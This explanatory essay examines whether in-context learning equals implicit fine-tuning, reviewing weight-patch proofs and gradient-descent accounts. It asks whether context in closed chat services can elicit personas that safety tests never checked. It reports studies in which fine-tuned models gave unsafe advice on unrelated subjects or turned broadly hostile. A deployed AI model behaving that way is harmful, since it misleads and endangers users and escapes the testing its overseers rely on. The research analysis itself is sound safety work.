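# In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning in closed chat services

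## How text and training each change what a chat model does

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to write replies by choosing one word, adding it to the text and computing again. The output depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training and fixed while the model is in use. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces the next word, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and stored memories.

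A company can change what a chat model does by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. Users can also get different answers by adding a few examples or a page of background to the chat. When text in the context changes what a model does without changing its weights, researchers call this in-context learning (ICL). *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the term to Brown and colleagues (2020), who used it for a model's ability to work out and perform a new task from its context alone, whether the context held examples or plain instructions.

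Some theorists hold that in-context learning is itself a kind of fine-tuning. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) call this fine-tuning "implicit" because the text has the effect of a small change to the weights without actually changing them. If they are right, the problems that fine-tuning can cause might also occur in the services through which most people use language models, even though those services don't let users change the weights.

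### From tokens to a rank-1 update

A model first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns every token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In the transformer, the usual design, each layer has two parts.

The attention part mixes information between tokens. In the sentence "The trophy would not fit in the case because it was too big", attention adds information from the vector for "trophy" to the vector for "it". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of weights, a matrix usually written W, passes the result through a simple non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

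The MLP processes one vector at a time, and earlier text affects its output only through the changes attention has already made to that vector. Suppose the weight is 3 and the input is 4, so the output is 12. Adding context raises the input to 5 and the output to 15. Someone who saw only the output could explain it equally well by an input of 4 and a weight of 3.75. The proofs that a context is equivalent to a weight change start from this ambiguity.

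With real matrices, the simplest way to make such a change is a rank-1 update. This is a table built from two lists of numbers, one down the side and one along the top, where each cell is the product of its two labels. Adding the table to W changes the output only for vectors that contain a particular pattern. The list along the top is that pattern, and the list down the side is what the update adds to the output, in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 update to it takes only 8,192. Dherin and colleagues showed that the effect of a context on an MLP layer can take exactly this form.

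### One lesson, taught both ways

Suppose a librarian wants to turn stiff overdue notices into friendly text messages. The quick way is to paste six old notices into a chatbot, each followed by the message she would have liked to send, and then a seventh notice with nothing after it. The model continues the pattern and writes the seventh message. Each of the six pairs is a "shot", and the method needs no training. The effect lasts only while the pairs stay in the context, so in a new chat the model goes back to its usual style.

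The slow way is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers. The librarian collects a few hundred pairs of notices and friendly messages and gives them to an engineer who has access to the weights. For each notice, a training program computes how likely the model is to produce the desired message, then uses gradient descent to adjust the weights so that the message becomes a little more likely. After enough rounds, the model writes friendly messages when given only a notice, for every user and in every conversation, and the pairs are no longer needed.

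Adjusting every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so engineers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). They freeze W and learn a small addition to it, which is the sum of a few rank-1 matrices. For the matrix above, a LoRA of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers to learn, about 0.4 per cent of the full count. A LoRA of rank 1 has the same shape as the update that a context implies, which is partly why the comparison between prompts and fine-tuning is so tempting.

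The same pairs can still do different amounts of good by the two routes. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, score each route by how many bits it saves the model on new questions, that is, by how much less the right answers surprise it. For both routes they prove the same identity:

expected saving = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The bits stored are the information about the new question that the model has kept, either in its weights or in the cache of intermediate vectors it builds while reading. The prior repair is a general correction to the model's predictions, and even irrelevant examples can supply it. Six messages about the wrong books would still teach the model to predict a short, cheerful text next. The decoding loss measures how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one it could make from what it has kept. Chlon and Huang fine-tuned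 GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the same data it had read in context, and found that reading alone had left its predictions at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token worse than they could have been.

### What a closed service keeps closed

A closed chat service is a deployed model whose users can supply text but cannot see, edit or fine-tune the weights. The ordinary ChatGPT website is one example. For years, OpenAI also let paying customers fine-tune some of its models through its programming interface (API), but it is phasing this out. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

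Text is another matter, and several parties supply it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, sorts the messages in a conversation by source. With stored memory added, the list looks roughly like this:

- The company that developed the model can insert system messages, which neither the deploying business nor the user necessarily sees.
- The business that deploys the model, say a shop with a customer-service bot, adds its own instructions. (OpenAI calls this business the "developer".) It can also insert "assistant" replies that the model never wrote.
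- The user types questions and pastes in or uploads material.
- Tools bring in retrieved documents, such as web pages and search results, along with the output of other programs.
- Stored memory carries facts from earlier chats into new ones as plain text, a design that Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

The model's own earlier replies go into the context as well, so a conversation partly feeds on itself.

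OpenAI ranks these sources by authority. System messages outrank the business's instructions, which outrank the user's. Tool output and quoted text have no authority, so by default the model should ignore any instructions in them. The ranking covers only which instructions the model should obey. A web page with no authority still becomes tokens that pass through the same attention layers as all other text. The ranking doesn't address whether those tokens shift the model's manner or values even when they contain no instructions.

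### Why a check of the default assistant may not be enough

A developer first trains a chat model to continue a very wide range of text, including novels, forum arguments, lab reports and speeches. To do this well, the model has to be able to write like many different people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use "persona" to mean a character that the model speaks and acts as, with its traits and values. A second phase, post-training, makes the helpful assistant the default persona. Context can do roughly the same thing. Marks and colleagues cite Askell and colleagues (2021), who got a usable assistant out of a raw model by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

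A model can still play the other characters after post-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three open models to play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. The default assistant was near one end of the main axis along which the roles differed, close to consultants and reviewers and far from bards and ghosts. They concluded that post-training steers a model towards this region but "only loosely tethers" it there.

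This matters for safety testing. A typical test puts many questions to the default assistant and grades the answers. It can measure that character well and still reveal little about another that a small push would bring out. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that fine-tuning can do this in five open models of 7 to 14 billion weights. They defined a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour with a short description, such as "unsafe", and measured the share of answers that showed it. After they trained the models on harmful medical advice, the models also gave unsafe answers on other subjects, including home repairs. On a suitably transformed scale, the rate of unsafe repair advice rose with the rate of unsafe medical advice along nearly the same straight line in all five models, and the line accounted for 97 per cent of the variation.

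LoRA's small weight change did not keep the damage local. In the model that Mukherjee and colleagues examined most closely, the line was about as steep with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. Training only the last few layers did reduce the spread. A tester who had approved the original model's answers on home repairs would have known very little about the fine-tuned version.

These experiments used small models and deliberately bad data, unlike most fine-tuning. The framing of the data also matters. Marks and colleagues point to experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it broadly hostile, but training on the same code did not when the prompts openly asked for insecure code. Still, nobody can check every related behaviour in advance. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process covers every context that arises in real use,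 and the same is presumably true of testing.

### The reply from closed weights, and an answer to it

A company can try to keep fine-tuning from bringing out unchecked characters by not letting anyone else fine-tune its model. It tests and serves a single set of weights. Customers of a closed service therefore cannot run the medical-advice experiment on the model, and nobody can remove its post-training and share the result, as people can with models whose weights are public.

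The counter-argument is that users do not need the weights, because they have the context. It has four premises:

1. A context acts on a model like a change to its weights.
2. Context can bring out the same personas that a small amount of fine-tuning brings out.
3. The change that context makes goes deeper than surface role-play.
4. Ordinary use supplies contexts that do this.

If all four hold, a closed service can present users with characters that nobody checked, even if no one changes the model's weights.

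The argument could work without premise 1, although it is the most striking premise. If experiments showed directly that prompts bring out the same personas as fine-tuning, the practical worry would stand, whatever the right theory of attention turned out to be. Premise 1 also does not establish premise 2. Even if every prompt corresponds to some weight change, fine-tuning with small weight changes might produce troubling behaviours that no prompt of a given limited length could.

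Premise 3 is included because chatbots play roles on request. Writing a poisoner's monologue for a novelist doesn't make a model dangerous. The model would count as dangerous if it showed the poisoner's traits where nothing in the context called for them, such as in its answer to a later question about cleaning products.

Who should worry depends on Premise 4. If it takes hundreds of carefully built examples to move a model, companies can treat the problem mostly as one of deliberate attack, but if a long and unhappy conversation is enough, many people will run into it by accident. Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions kept their models in the default persona, while emotional disclosures and requests to reflect on the model's own workings drew them away from it.

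Even if the counter-argument were entirely right, it would show only that keeping the weights closed is not sufficient by itself. The company would still have other defences. It can read the text going in and out of the model, which it could not do if someone else ran a copy of the weights on their own computer. OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers around its models.

### Four things "equivalent" can mean

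Much of the dispute is about whether context and fine-tuning are equivalent, and people use "equivalent" for at least four different relations. The librarian's six examples are enough to distinguish these relations.

The weakest is *same output by algebra*. Given the six pairs and a particular seventh notice, there is a change to the weights, called a weight patch, that makes the model produce exactly the same output without the pairs as it would have produced with them. Dherin and colleagues note that the hardware never computes this patch. The patch also depends on the token the model is processing, so for transformers in general no single fixed patch exactly reproduces the effect of the pairs. The identity holds even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and cannot follow examples, so it does not show that any useful learning is taking place.

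The *same learning algorithm* claim is that, as the model reads each pair, its internal computation carries out the steps that gradient descent would have taken on that pair. Matching answers would not prove this, since different procedures can produce the same answer. Writing the weight patches as gradient steps would not prove it either because, as Dherin and colleagues note, any sequence of additions to the weights can be written that way if one chooses a convenient objective. One would have to show that the objective is the task itself and that a trained model actually carries out these steps.

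*Same behaviour* refers only to the model's answers, not to what happens inside it. Researchers give one copy of the model the pairs in its context, fine-tune another copy on them, ask both the same questions and compare the answers. This is probably all that matters to the librarian. For safety, the informative questions are those unrelated to overdue books, because the medical-advice models went wrong on questions outside their training topic. Two copies that match on one set of questions can still differ on another.

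*Same internal state* means that the two copies have similar vectors while they answer. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which training data, system prompts and in-context examples all shifted models' internal states along the same directions for traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. This is good evidence that training and text work through shared mechanisms. But a direction is only one feature among thousands, and two copies could match on it yet differ in how strongly it affects their behavior or how long the shift lasts after the subject changes.

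Evidence for one of these relations is not evidence for the others. An exact algebraic identity cannot be used to predict how the model will answer a question for which nobody has computed the patch, and identical answers can come from quite different internal procedures. The premises of the counter-argument therefore need different kinds of evidence. Theorists usually defend premise 1 with algebra or with claims about the learning algorithm, whereas premise 2 is about behaviour. Premise 3 needs evidence about behaviour on unrelated questions, ideally with measurements of internal state. Premise 4 depends on what people type, paste and store, so no form of equivalence is evidence for or against it.

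## Proofs that the effect of a context can be written as a weight change

In July 2025, Dherin and colleagues at Google Research published a mathematical proof that supports premise 1 of the counter-argument, that a context acts on a model like a change to its weights. The proof shows only that the context and the weight change algebraically give the same output, which is the weakest kind of equivalence. The derivation is short, and most of the result's limits are visible in the formula.

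### Deriving the patch

The attention part of a transformer layer produces a vector for each token. Theorists call the token under study the query, which could be the last token of the librarian's seventh notice. At a given layer, its vector is a when the notice stands alone and a′ when the six example pairs come before it. The difference, δA = a′ − a, is everything the examples contribute to this token at this layer. The theorem also covers removing only part of the context, so a company's own instructions could stay in place in both cases.

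The MLP begins by multiplying its input by the matrix W. It computes Wa′ with the examples and Wa without them. We want a change to the weights, ΔW, that makes the second calculation come out like the first:

(W + ΔW) a = W a′

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves

ΔW a = W δA

Dherin and colleagues call this the representation-matching equation. Any ΔW that satisfies it works, because the rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers as it would with the examples and so produces the same output.

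A great many tables satisfy the equation, because it puts only one condition on each row. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest solution, measured by the Frobenius norm (square every cell, add the squares and take the root). Each row of ΔW has to give a particular number when multiplied by a, and the shortest row that does so points in the same direction as a. Every row is therefore a multiple of a, which makes the whole table a rank-1 update:

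ΔW = (W δA) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. When the MLP receives a, the vector it would have received without the context, the update adds WδA, the shift that the context causes. The formula works whenever a is not all zeros.

### Two queries, two patches

A layer with two-number vectors is enough to see the formula at work. Let

W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]

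where each inner bracket is a row. Suppose the attention output for some query is a = (1, 0) without the context and a′ = (1, 1) with it.

1. The context's contribution is δA = (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1).
2. Multiplying by W gives WδA = (2, 1).
3. Since ‖a‖² = 1, the patch is the column (2, 1) times the row (1, 0), so ΔW = [[2, 0], [1, 0]].
4. The patched matrix is W + ΔW = [[3, 2], [1, 1]].

The original weights with the context give W(1, 1) = (3, 1), and the patched weights without it give the same output, (W + ΔW)(1, 0) = (3, 1).

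Suppose we keep the patched weights for a second query, whose attention output is (0, 1) without the context and again (1, 1) with it. With the context, the original weights still give (3, 1). Without it, the patched weights give (2, 1), the same as the original weights would. The patch has no effect because its trigger is (1, 0), and (0, 1) has no component in that direction. To reproduce the effect of the context for this query, we need a different patch, [[0, 1], [0, 0]].

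Dherin and colleagues prove the general version, that the patch leaves the layer's response unchanged for every vector at right angles to a. They present this as a merit because the update disturbs as little as possible. It also means that a patch computed for one query affects another only to the extent that their vectors overlap. For a second vector b, the patch adds WδA(a·b)/‖a‖², which may differ from the change the context would have made.

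Every token the model reads or writes is a new query, so the equivalent weight change differs from token to token. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, derived a separate rank-1 update for every position in a text, for later layers as well as the first. They also compared the last token's updates across the layers of a small transformer they had trained to fit linear functions, and found no consistent relation between them.

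### From the toy layer to Gemma and Llama

Real transformers complicate the derivation, most importantly through the skip connection, which adds the attention output to the MLP's result so that part of the signal bypasses the MLP. In the worked example, matching the MLP's output is not enough, because the skip connection would still carry (1, 0) instead of (1, 1). Something else must supply the missing (0, 1).

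Dherin and colleagues put it into the bias, a list of constants that the MLP adds at the end. They tested both corrections in every layer of a 10-layer transformer they had trained on linear regression, the task of working out a linear function from sample points. The original model with the context and the patched model without it matched to about one part in a million at every layer.

Many current models have no such bias. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to these designs. In Google's Gemma models, the MLP has two input matrices instead of one, and the model rescales vectors to a standard length before and after the MLP. The same formula gives each input matrix its own rank-1 patch. The correction for the bypass goes into the final scaling step, which has one adjustable number for each entry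 of the vector. In Llama and Falcon, another rank-1 patch to the MLP's last matrix can make this correction. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs and blends their outputs, the active experts share the correction.

Goldwaser and colleagues reduce all these cases to two conditions on an MLP:

- Some change to its weights must be able to imitate any change to its input.
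- Some change to its weights must be able to add any desired vector to its output.

When both conditions hold and no relevant vector is zero, an exact patch exists. Goldwaser and colleagues also describe a design for which no exact patch exists. In this design, a layer rescales its output to a standard length with fixed scaling numbers, which limits the size of the MLP's contribution, and the shift from attention can exceed that limit. They say that no real model is built this way.

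The algorithm for a whole model works one layer at a time. It first runs the original model with the full context and records the output of every layer, then starts again without the context. At the first layer, it computes the patch that makes the output equal the recorded one, applies it, and passes the patched layer's actual output to the second layer. It repeats this for each layer up to the top. Each patch is computed from the previous layer's actual output, so later layers correct earlier rounding errors.

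The researchers tested this on the versions of Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion weights. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars "from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot". The original model received the prompt and wrote the forecast. The patched model received neither the prompt nor the words written so far. At each step, the researchers computed a new set of patches that absorbed all of that text and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. When the predictions differed, they recorded a mismatch and continued with the original model's choice.

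With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same token every time. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5 per cent of tokens, because the formula for Gemma's scaling step divides by numbers close to zero. A version of the patch that avoids most of this division restored agreement to 100 per cent. Falcon, which lacks this scaling step, matched perfectly in both formats. The method also worked when part of Gemma's context was an image.

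These tests confirm the algebra and show that rounding errors stay manageable in a real model. They were almost certain to succeed, because the algorithm first runs the original model with the context and then builds patches to reproduce the result. Goldwaser and colleagues describe their framework as a way to understand what context does to each token, rather than a method for running models efficiently.

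### The search for one patch that serves every question

Fine-tuning leaves a model with one set of weights for all queries. For a context to count as fine-tuning in this sense, a single weight change should reproduce its effect on every query.

In the worked example, the sum of the two patches, [[2, 1], [1, 0]], works for both queries, giving (3, 1) each time. It already has rank 2. Suppose a third query has the attention output (1, 1) both with and without the context. The right answer is still (3, 1), but the combined patch gives (6, 2). Because (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix adds the shifts for those two vectors, even though the context doesn't shift the output for this query. In general, a fixed patch to W can be exact for as many queries as the vectors have entries, provided that none of those vectors is a linear combination of the others. For more queries than that,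 it is exact only if the context's effect happens to be linear.

The usual remedy is least squares, which picks the table with the smallest total squared error over a set of sample queries. For these three queries, that table gives (2, 0.67), (2, 0.67) and (4, 1.33). The second number is too small by a third in the first two answers and too large by a third in the last.

A fixed and exact conversion is possible in one setting, linear attention, a simplified form of attention in which the context adds up to a single table that the model applies to every query. In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found no general way to fold a prompt into the existing weights of such a layer, but they could do it after adding new bias terms. The method of Dherin and colleagues needs no new parameters and works with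 ordinary attention, but its weight change depends on the query.

They also tried the least-squares approach and called the result a "thought patch". On a one-layer transformer trained for linear regression, they fitted a patch to between 1 and 100 sample queries and tested it on 100 new ones. With few samples, the patch fitted those samples but did badly on the new queries. The gap in performance between the sample queries and the new ones narrowed steadily as they added samples.

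Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tested the idea on the version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights. They ran the model on a few completed examples, with and without an instruction, and recorded how the instruction shifted the attention output at each layer. From these shifts they computed two corrections. The first is the average shift, which they show is the least-squares choice. Researchers had already been steering models by adding average differences of this kind to the internal vectors. The second is a matrix, also fitted by least squares. They then applied the corrections and tested the model without the instruction. The translation scores below measure similarity in meaning, and the rest measure accuracy.

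| Task | Original model with the prompt | Patched model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three single digits | 100% | 100% |
| French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Capital city of a given country | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up entries in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

They also condensed an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely. The comments started out 90.5 per cent toxic. The patch brought this down to 6.2 per cent and the prompt to 6.7 per cent, although the patched model's rewrites stayed less close to the reference versions in meaning. Ten examples were enough to fit this patch. An instruction about what to do, or how to sound, seems to survive the compression better than one that depends on recalling many separate facts. (The patch for capitals had only five examples behind it, which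 may account for some of its poor showing.)

The dictionary patch also worked less well on new wordings. When Mazzawi and colleagues asked for the same 32 entries in wordings they had not used to fit the patch, accuracy fell from 91 to 42.7 per cent. With four entries, it fell from 100 to 83.3 per cent. They attribute this to overfitting, since the patch had partly learned the form of the questions. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reports results for a cruder patch, a single fixed rank-1 update in the style of Dherin and colleagues, averaged over 16 queries. It reached about 13 per cent on simple word tasks, compared with 89 per cent for examples in the prompt.

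Engineers have found a more modest use for the method in saving memory. A model that has read a long document keeps a large cache of intermediate vectors, and services may want to discard part of it. *PatchKV* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fits one patch per document to make up for what the smaller cache has lost. On a reading-comprehension test, cutting the cache to a fifth of its size raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the right text, from 8.8 to 18.2. A patch fitted while the model repeated the document brought perplexity back down to 12.2, but one fitted on the model's answers to general instructions, such as a request to list the key facts, left it at 17.0. Lee and colleagues point out that the equation for a single token has infinitely many solutions, and none of them has to work for any other token. The quality of a shared patch therefore depends heavily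 on the text used to fit it.

The strongest results come from training the weight change instead of calculating it with a formula. In *Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the model reads the context and acts as teacher. A second copy, the student, does not see the context and learns to match the teacher's predictions and internal vectors on questions the model has generated in anticipation of later use. Training changes only some newly added MLP weights. After 50 successive factual edits to a model with 14 billion weights, the student recovered 88.9 per cent of the improvement that the contexts had produced and kept 99.8 per cent of its performance on other matters.

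So a single weight change can often have the same effect as a context, at least approximately. This last method, though, is fine-tuning that uses the context as a source of training data. Its success is evidence that training can reproduce the effect of a prompt, but much weaker evidence that a model processing a prompt is already doing something like training.

### An identity that holds for any text

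The exact theorem shows very little about learning because its assumptions are so weak. It holds for untrained weights and for any text. There is an equivalent weight change for six good examples, six misleading ones, or a page of random characters.

The theorem doesn't require attention. It holds for any layer that can take in extra context, such as a recurrent neural network (RNN), an older design that reads a text one token at a time. Dherin and colleagues built a model with an RNN in place of attention and measured how much the patch changed as the context grew. The changes shrank towards zero with attention but stayed erratic with the RNN, which they think helps explain why RNNs are poor at learning from context. That may be right, but both designs have exact patches, so having one can't be what makes a model good at learning from context. The explanation has to lie in what δA contains,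 which the theorem takes as given.

This is also why the theorem can't be used to predict the model's behaviour. Computing δA requires running the model with the context, which already produces the output one wanted to predict.

Dherin and colleagues add the context one token at a time and show that the patch grows in steps that have the form of gradient descent. This result also needs careful interpretation because, as the previous section noted, any sequence of additions can take this form. In that section's example, context in effect raised a single weight from 3 to 3.75. If the "loss" is defined as −0.75 times the weight, its slope is −0.75, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 raises the weight by 0.75. This method needs a new loss at every step, and a loss of this kind has no lowest point for the learner to approach.

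For Dherin and colleagues, the substantive part is the particular gradient, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output and is zero when a token changes nothing. Goldwaser and colleagues claim more for their own version, writing that the weight shifts "are not merely algebraic rearrangements". But they also define the loss from the shift that the patch has to produce, and when they add up the steps, everything cancels except the difference between the start and the end, so it is hard to see what this adds to the original identity.

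An experiment by Dherin and colleagues is better evidence. They took a one-layer transformer trained for linear regression and gave it examples of a new function in its context. Separately, they fine-tuned the MLP weights on the same examples, one at a time. The error on a test question fell in much the same way in both cases, and the weight change equivalent to the context pointed in a closely similar direction to the one from fine-tuning. The identity alone would not have predicted this. But the model was tiny, its inputs had two numbers each, and it had been trained on exactly this task. In a construction by von Oswald and colleagues (2023), which uses linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the match to a real gradient step is exact. These results don't show whether large models trained on ordinary text behave like this, and Goldwaser and colleagues caution that the existence of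 a patch doesn't show that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm.

The patch also need not be small. "Minimal" means only that no smaller patch to W satisfies the matching equation. The patch's Frobenius norm is ‖WδA‖/‖a‖. In the first worked query this is √5, or about 2.2, which is nearly as large as the norm of W itself, √6, or about 2.4. The patch would be larger if a were shorter. In Gemma, Goldwaser and colleagues found patches that were generally small next to the original weights, but they measured only a handful of prompts. The size also depends on which patch one chooses, and their more stable version was much smaller than the direct one.

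The theorem also doesn't determine where in the model the context acts. Goldwaser and colleagues note that changing the last layer alone could in principle reproduce the context's whole effect, though rounding errors prevent this in practice. They spread the patch over all the layers to keep each change as small as possible. Fine-tuning doesn't inherently minimize the change to each layer. It follows the gradient of the training loss, often changing the attention weights too, and the result applies to every later query. Two weight changes can therefore have exactly the same effect on one token and have nothing else in common.

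The most important point for the safety argument is that the theorem starts from a context and produces a weight change. The worry about closed chat services is the converse, that some text might have the same effect as a given troublesome weight change. The formula doesn't guarantee that such a text exists, because δA has to be a shift that attention can produce from actual tokens.

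## Whether trained models learn from examples by gradient descent

A weight patch exists for any text, whether or not the model has learned anything from it. A stronger version of premise 1 is that a model performs gradient descent on the examples as it reads them. Researchers have shown that small transformers trained on simple numerical tasks do something very close to this. The evidence that language models do it is much weaker.

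### One gradient step inside an attention layer

A rule with a single weight is enough to show the idea. Suppose the context contains two pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. The learner predicts y = wx and starts with w = 0. Its loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½[(w × 1 − 2)² + (w × 2 − 4)²]

At w = 0 the slope of this loss is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent raises the weight to 1.0, so the learner predicts 3 for the input 3. (The right answer is 6, which takes more steps to approach.)

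An attention layer can arrive at the same number without storing w anywhere. Attention gives each earlier token a score by multiplying that token's "key" by the current token's "query", then adds up the tokens' "values" in proportion to their scores. Let the query be 3, the keys the inputs 1 and 2, and the values the outputs 2 and 4. With the step size in front, the sum is

0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 3 = 3

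Gradient descent and attention do the same arithmetic in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into a weight and then applies it to 3, while attention compares each example with 3 and then combines the results.

A second layer can take a second step if the first layer changes the data, where a training program would change the weight. With w = 1, the learner predicts 1 and 2 for the two examples, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. If the first layer has replaced the outputs 2 and 4 with these errors, the same sum in the next layer gives 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) × 3 = 1.5, and the prediction rises from 3 to 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

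*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version, for inputs and outputs with any number of entries. The proof uses linear attention, which omits softmax. In ordinary attention, softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. In the example, it would turn the scores 3 and 6 into shares of about 5 and 95 per cent, so the sum would become a weighted average of 2 and 4, about 3.9, before any rescaling.

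### What training on regression produces

A proof that a layer can take a gradient step doesn't show that training will produce such a layer. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a layer on linear regression. Each prompt contained examples of a new random linear function, a kind of test taken from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). On 10,000 new functions, the layer's predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step with the best step size.

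After a simple rescaling, the researchers could average the trained weights with the hand-built ones from the proof and get the same loss. They also tried inputs larger than any in training, and the layer and the gradient step went wrong in the same way. An exact least-squares solver would have handled the larger inputs correctly, so this shared failure is good evidence that the layer uses gradient descent.

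Models with several layers fit the description less neatly because they did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, but for five layers they had to tune ten extra settings, which makes the match less informative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes a related variant that rescales each direction according to how much the inputs usually vary in it, a scaling the model learns from its training problems. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied a two-layer model whose layers share their weights and whose inputs have two numbers, and found that the best weights also rotate the gradient when the context has 15 or more examples.

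*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) studied ordinary transformers, with softmax and MLPs, and found that the algorithm they used seemed to change with depth. A one-layer model was closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, which fits the examples while penalising large weights. Models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, which would give 6 straight away in the worked example. When the researchers added noise to the examples, the model followed the ridge solution that is statistically optimal for that amount of noise.

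They also trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate results from the model's internal vectors. The sum of inputs times outputs (10 in the worked example) became readable around layer 7, and the fitted weight around layer 12. So the model seems to build a solution in a sensible order. But both gradient descent and exact methods need that sum, so the probes can't show which the model uses.

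### The extension to GPT models

All these models were trained only on lists of number pairs. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the claim for language models trained on ordinary text and described in-context learning as "implicit finetuning".

Dai and colleagues also drop the softmax in their derivation. The attention output for a query q then becomes (W₀ + ΔW)q, where W₀ comes from the question and ΔW from the examples. Each example token adds a rank-1 matrix to ΔW, the outer product of its value and its key. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, each training example also adds a rank-1 matrix to the weights, the outer product of an error and an input. They therefore interpret the values as "meta-gradients".

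The two formulas have the same shape, but an error signal has to come from comparing a prediction with a right answer, and nothing in this derivation requires the values to come from such a comparison. Like the weight patch, the derivation holds even for random weights. In the regression models, by contrast, von Oswald and colleagues had identified the loss.

The case therefore depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues took GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and six classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. One copy of each model read up to 32 examples in its context. They fine-tuned another copy on the same examples, once each and in the same order, changing only the matrices that produce keys and values. They then compared the two copies in four ways:

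| Measure | What it compares | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rec2FTP | Of the questions that fine-tuning newly got right, the share that context also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| SimAOU | Direction of the change in attention output (1 is identical, 0 unrelated) | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| SimAM | Similarity to the in-context attention pattern, before and after fine-tuning | 0.338 to 0.442 | 0.355 to 0.434 |
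| Kendall | Agreement on which example tokens get most attention | 0.193 | 0.214 |

The first figure is the most impressive, but it is the weakest evidence about the algorithm. On one sentiment task, the smaller model was right 92.7 per cent of the time with examples in context and 73.9 per cent after fine-tuning. A method that accurate will be right in most of the cases where a weaker one is right, however either works. The internal similarities were low, although random changes scored close to zero on SimAOU and Kendall, the two measures on which Dai and colleagues tested them.

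### An untrained model scores about as well

Random changes were too easy a comparison. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with untrained models in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. Untrained models can't learn from examples in their context, yet they scored at least as high as trained models on four of five tasks on a corrected version of SimAOU. The results were more mixed on a corrected measure of attention patterns, where trained models scored higher on three tasks, including one by a wide margin. Some of the similarity evidently comes from the architecture and from using the same text twice.

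Deutch and colleagues had to correct SimAOU because Dai and colleagues rescaled each attention output to a standard length before measuring how it had changed. If two unrelated random changes both lengthen a vector, rescaling shrinks the original vector's contribution to both results, so the two measured differences share a component. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two large random changes can therefore score 0.25, more than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

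In-context learning also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in how information flows between layers. When a model reads examples, layer 5's computation depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the update to layer 5 depends on the error at the top of the model, which travels back through the later layers. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent without this backward flow, in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns from its own error. This raised the corrected SimAOU score to 0.167, which is still low, and they couldn't rule out that the improvement came simply from larger updates.

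Their most useful point for the safety argument is that researchers use "gradient descent" to mean two different things. In the regression studies, the model improves a small function that exists only in its internal vectors, such as the single weight w above. Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. Even a complete proof of the first claim would not establish the second. The medical-advice experiments in the first section changed the weights that a model uses for every subject, and fitting a small temporary function to examples need not produce the same side effects.

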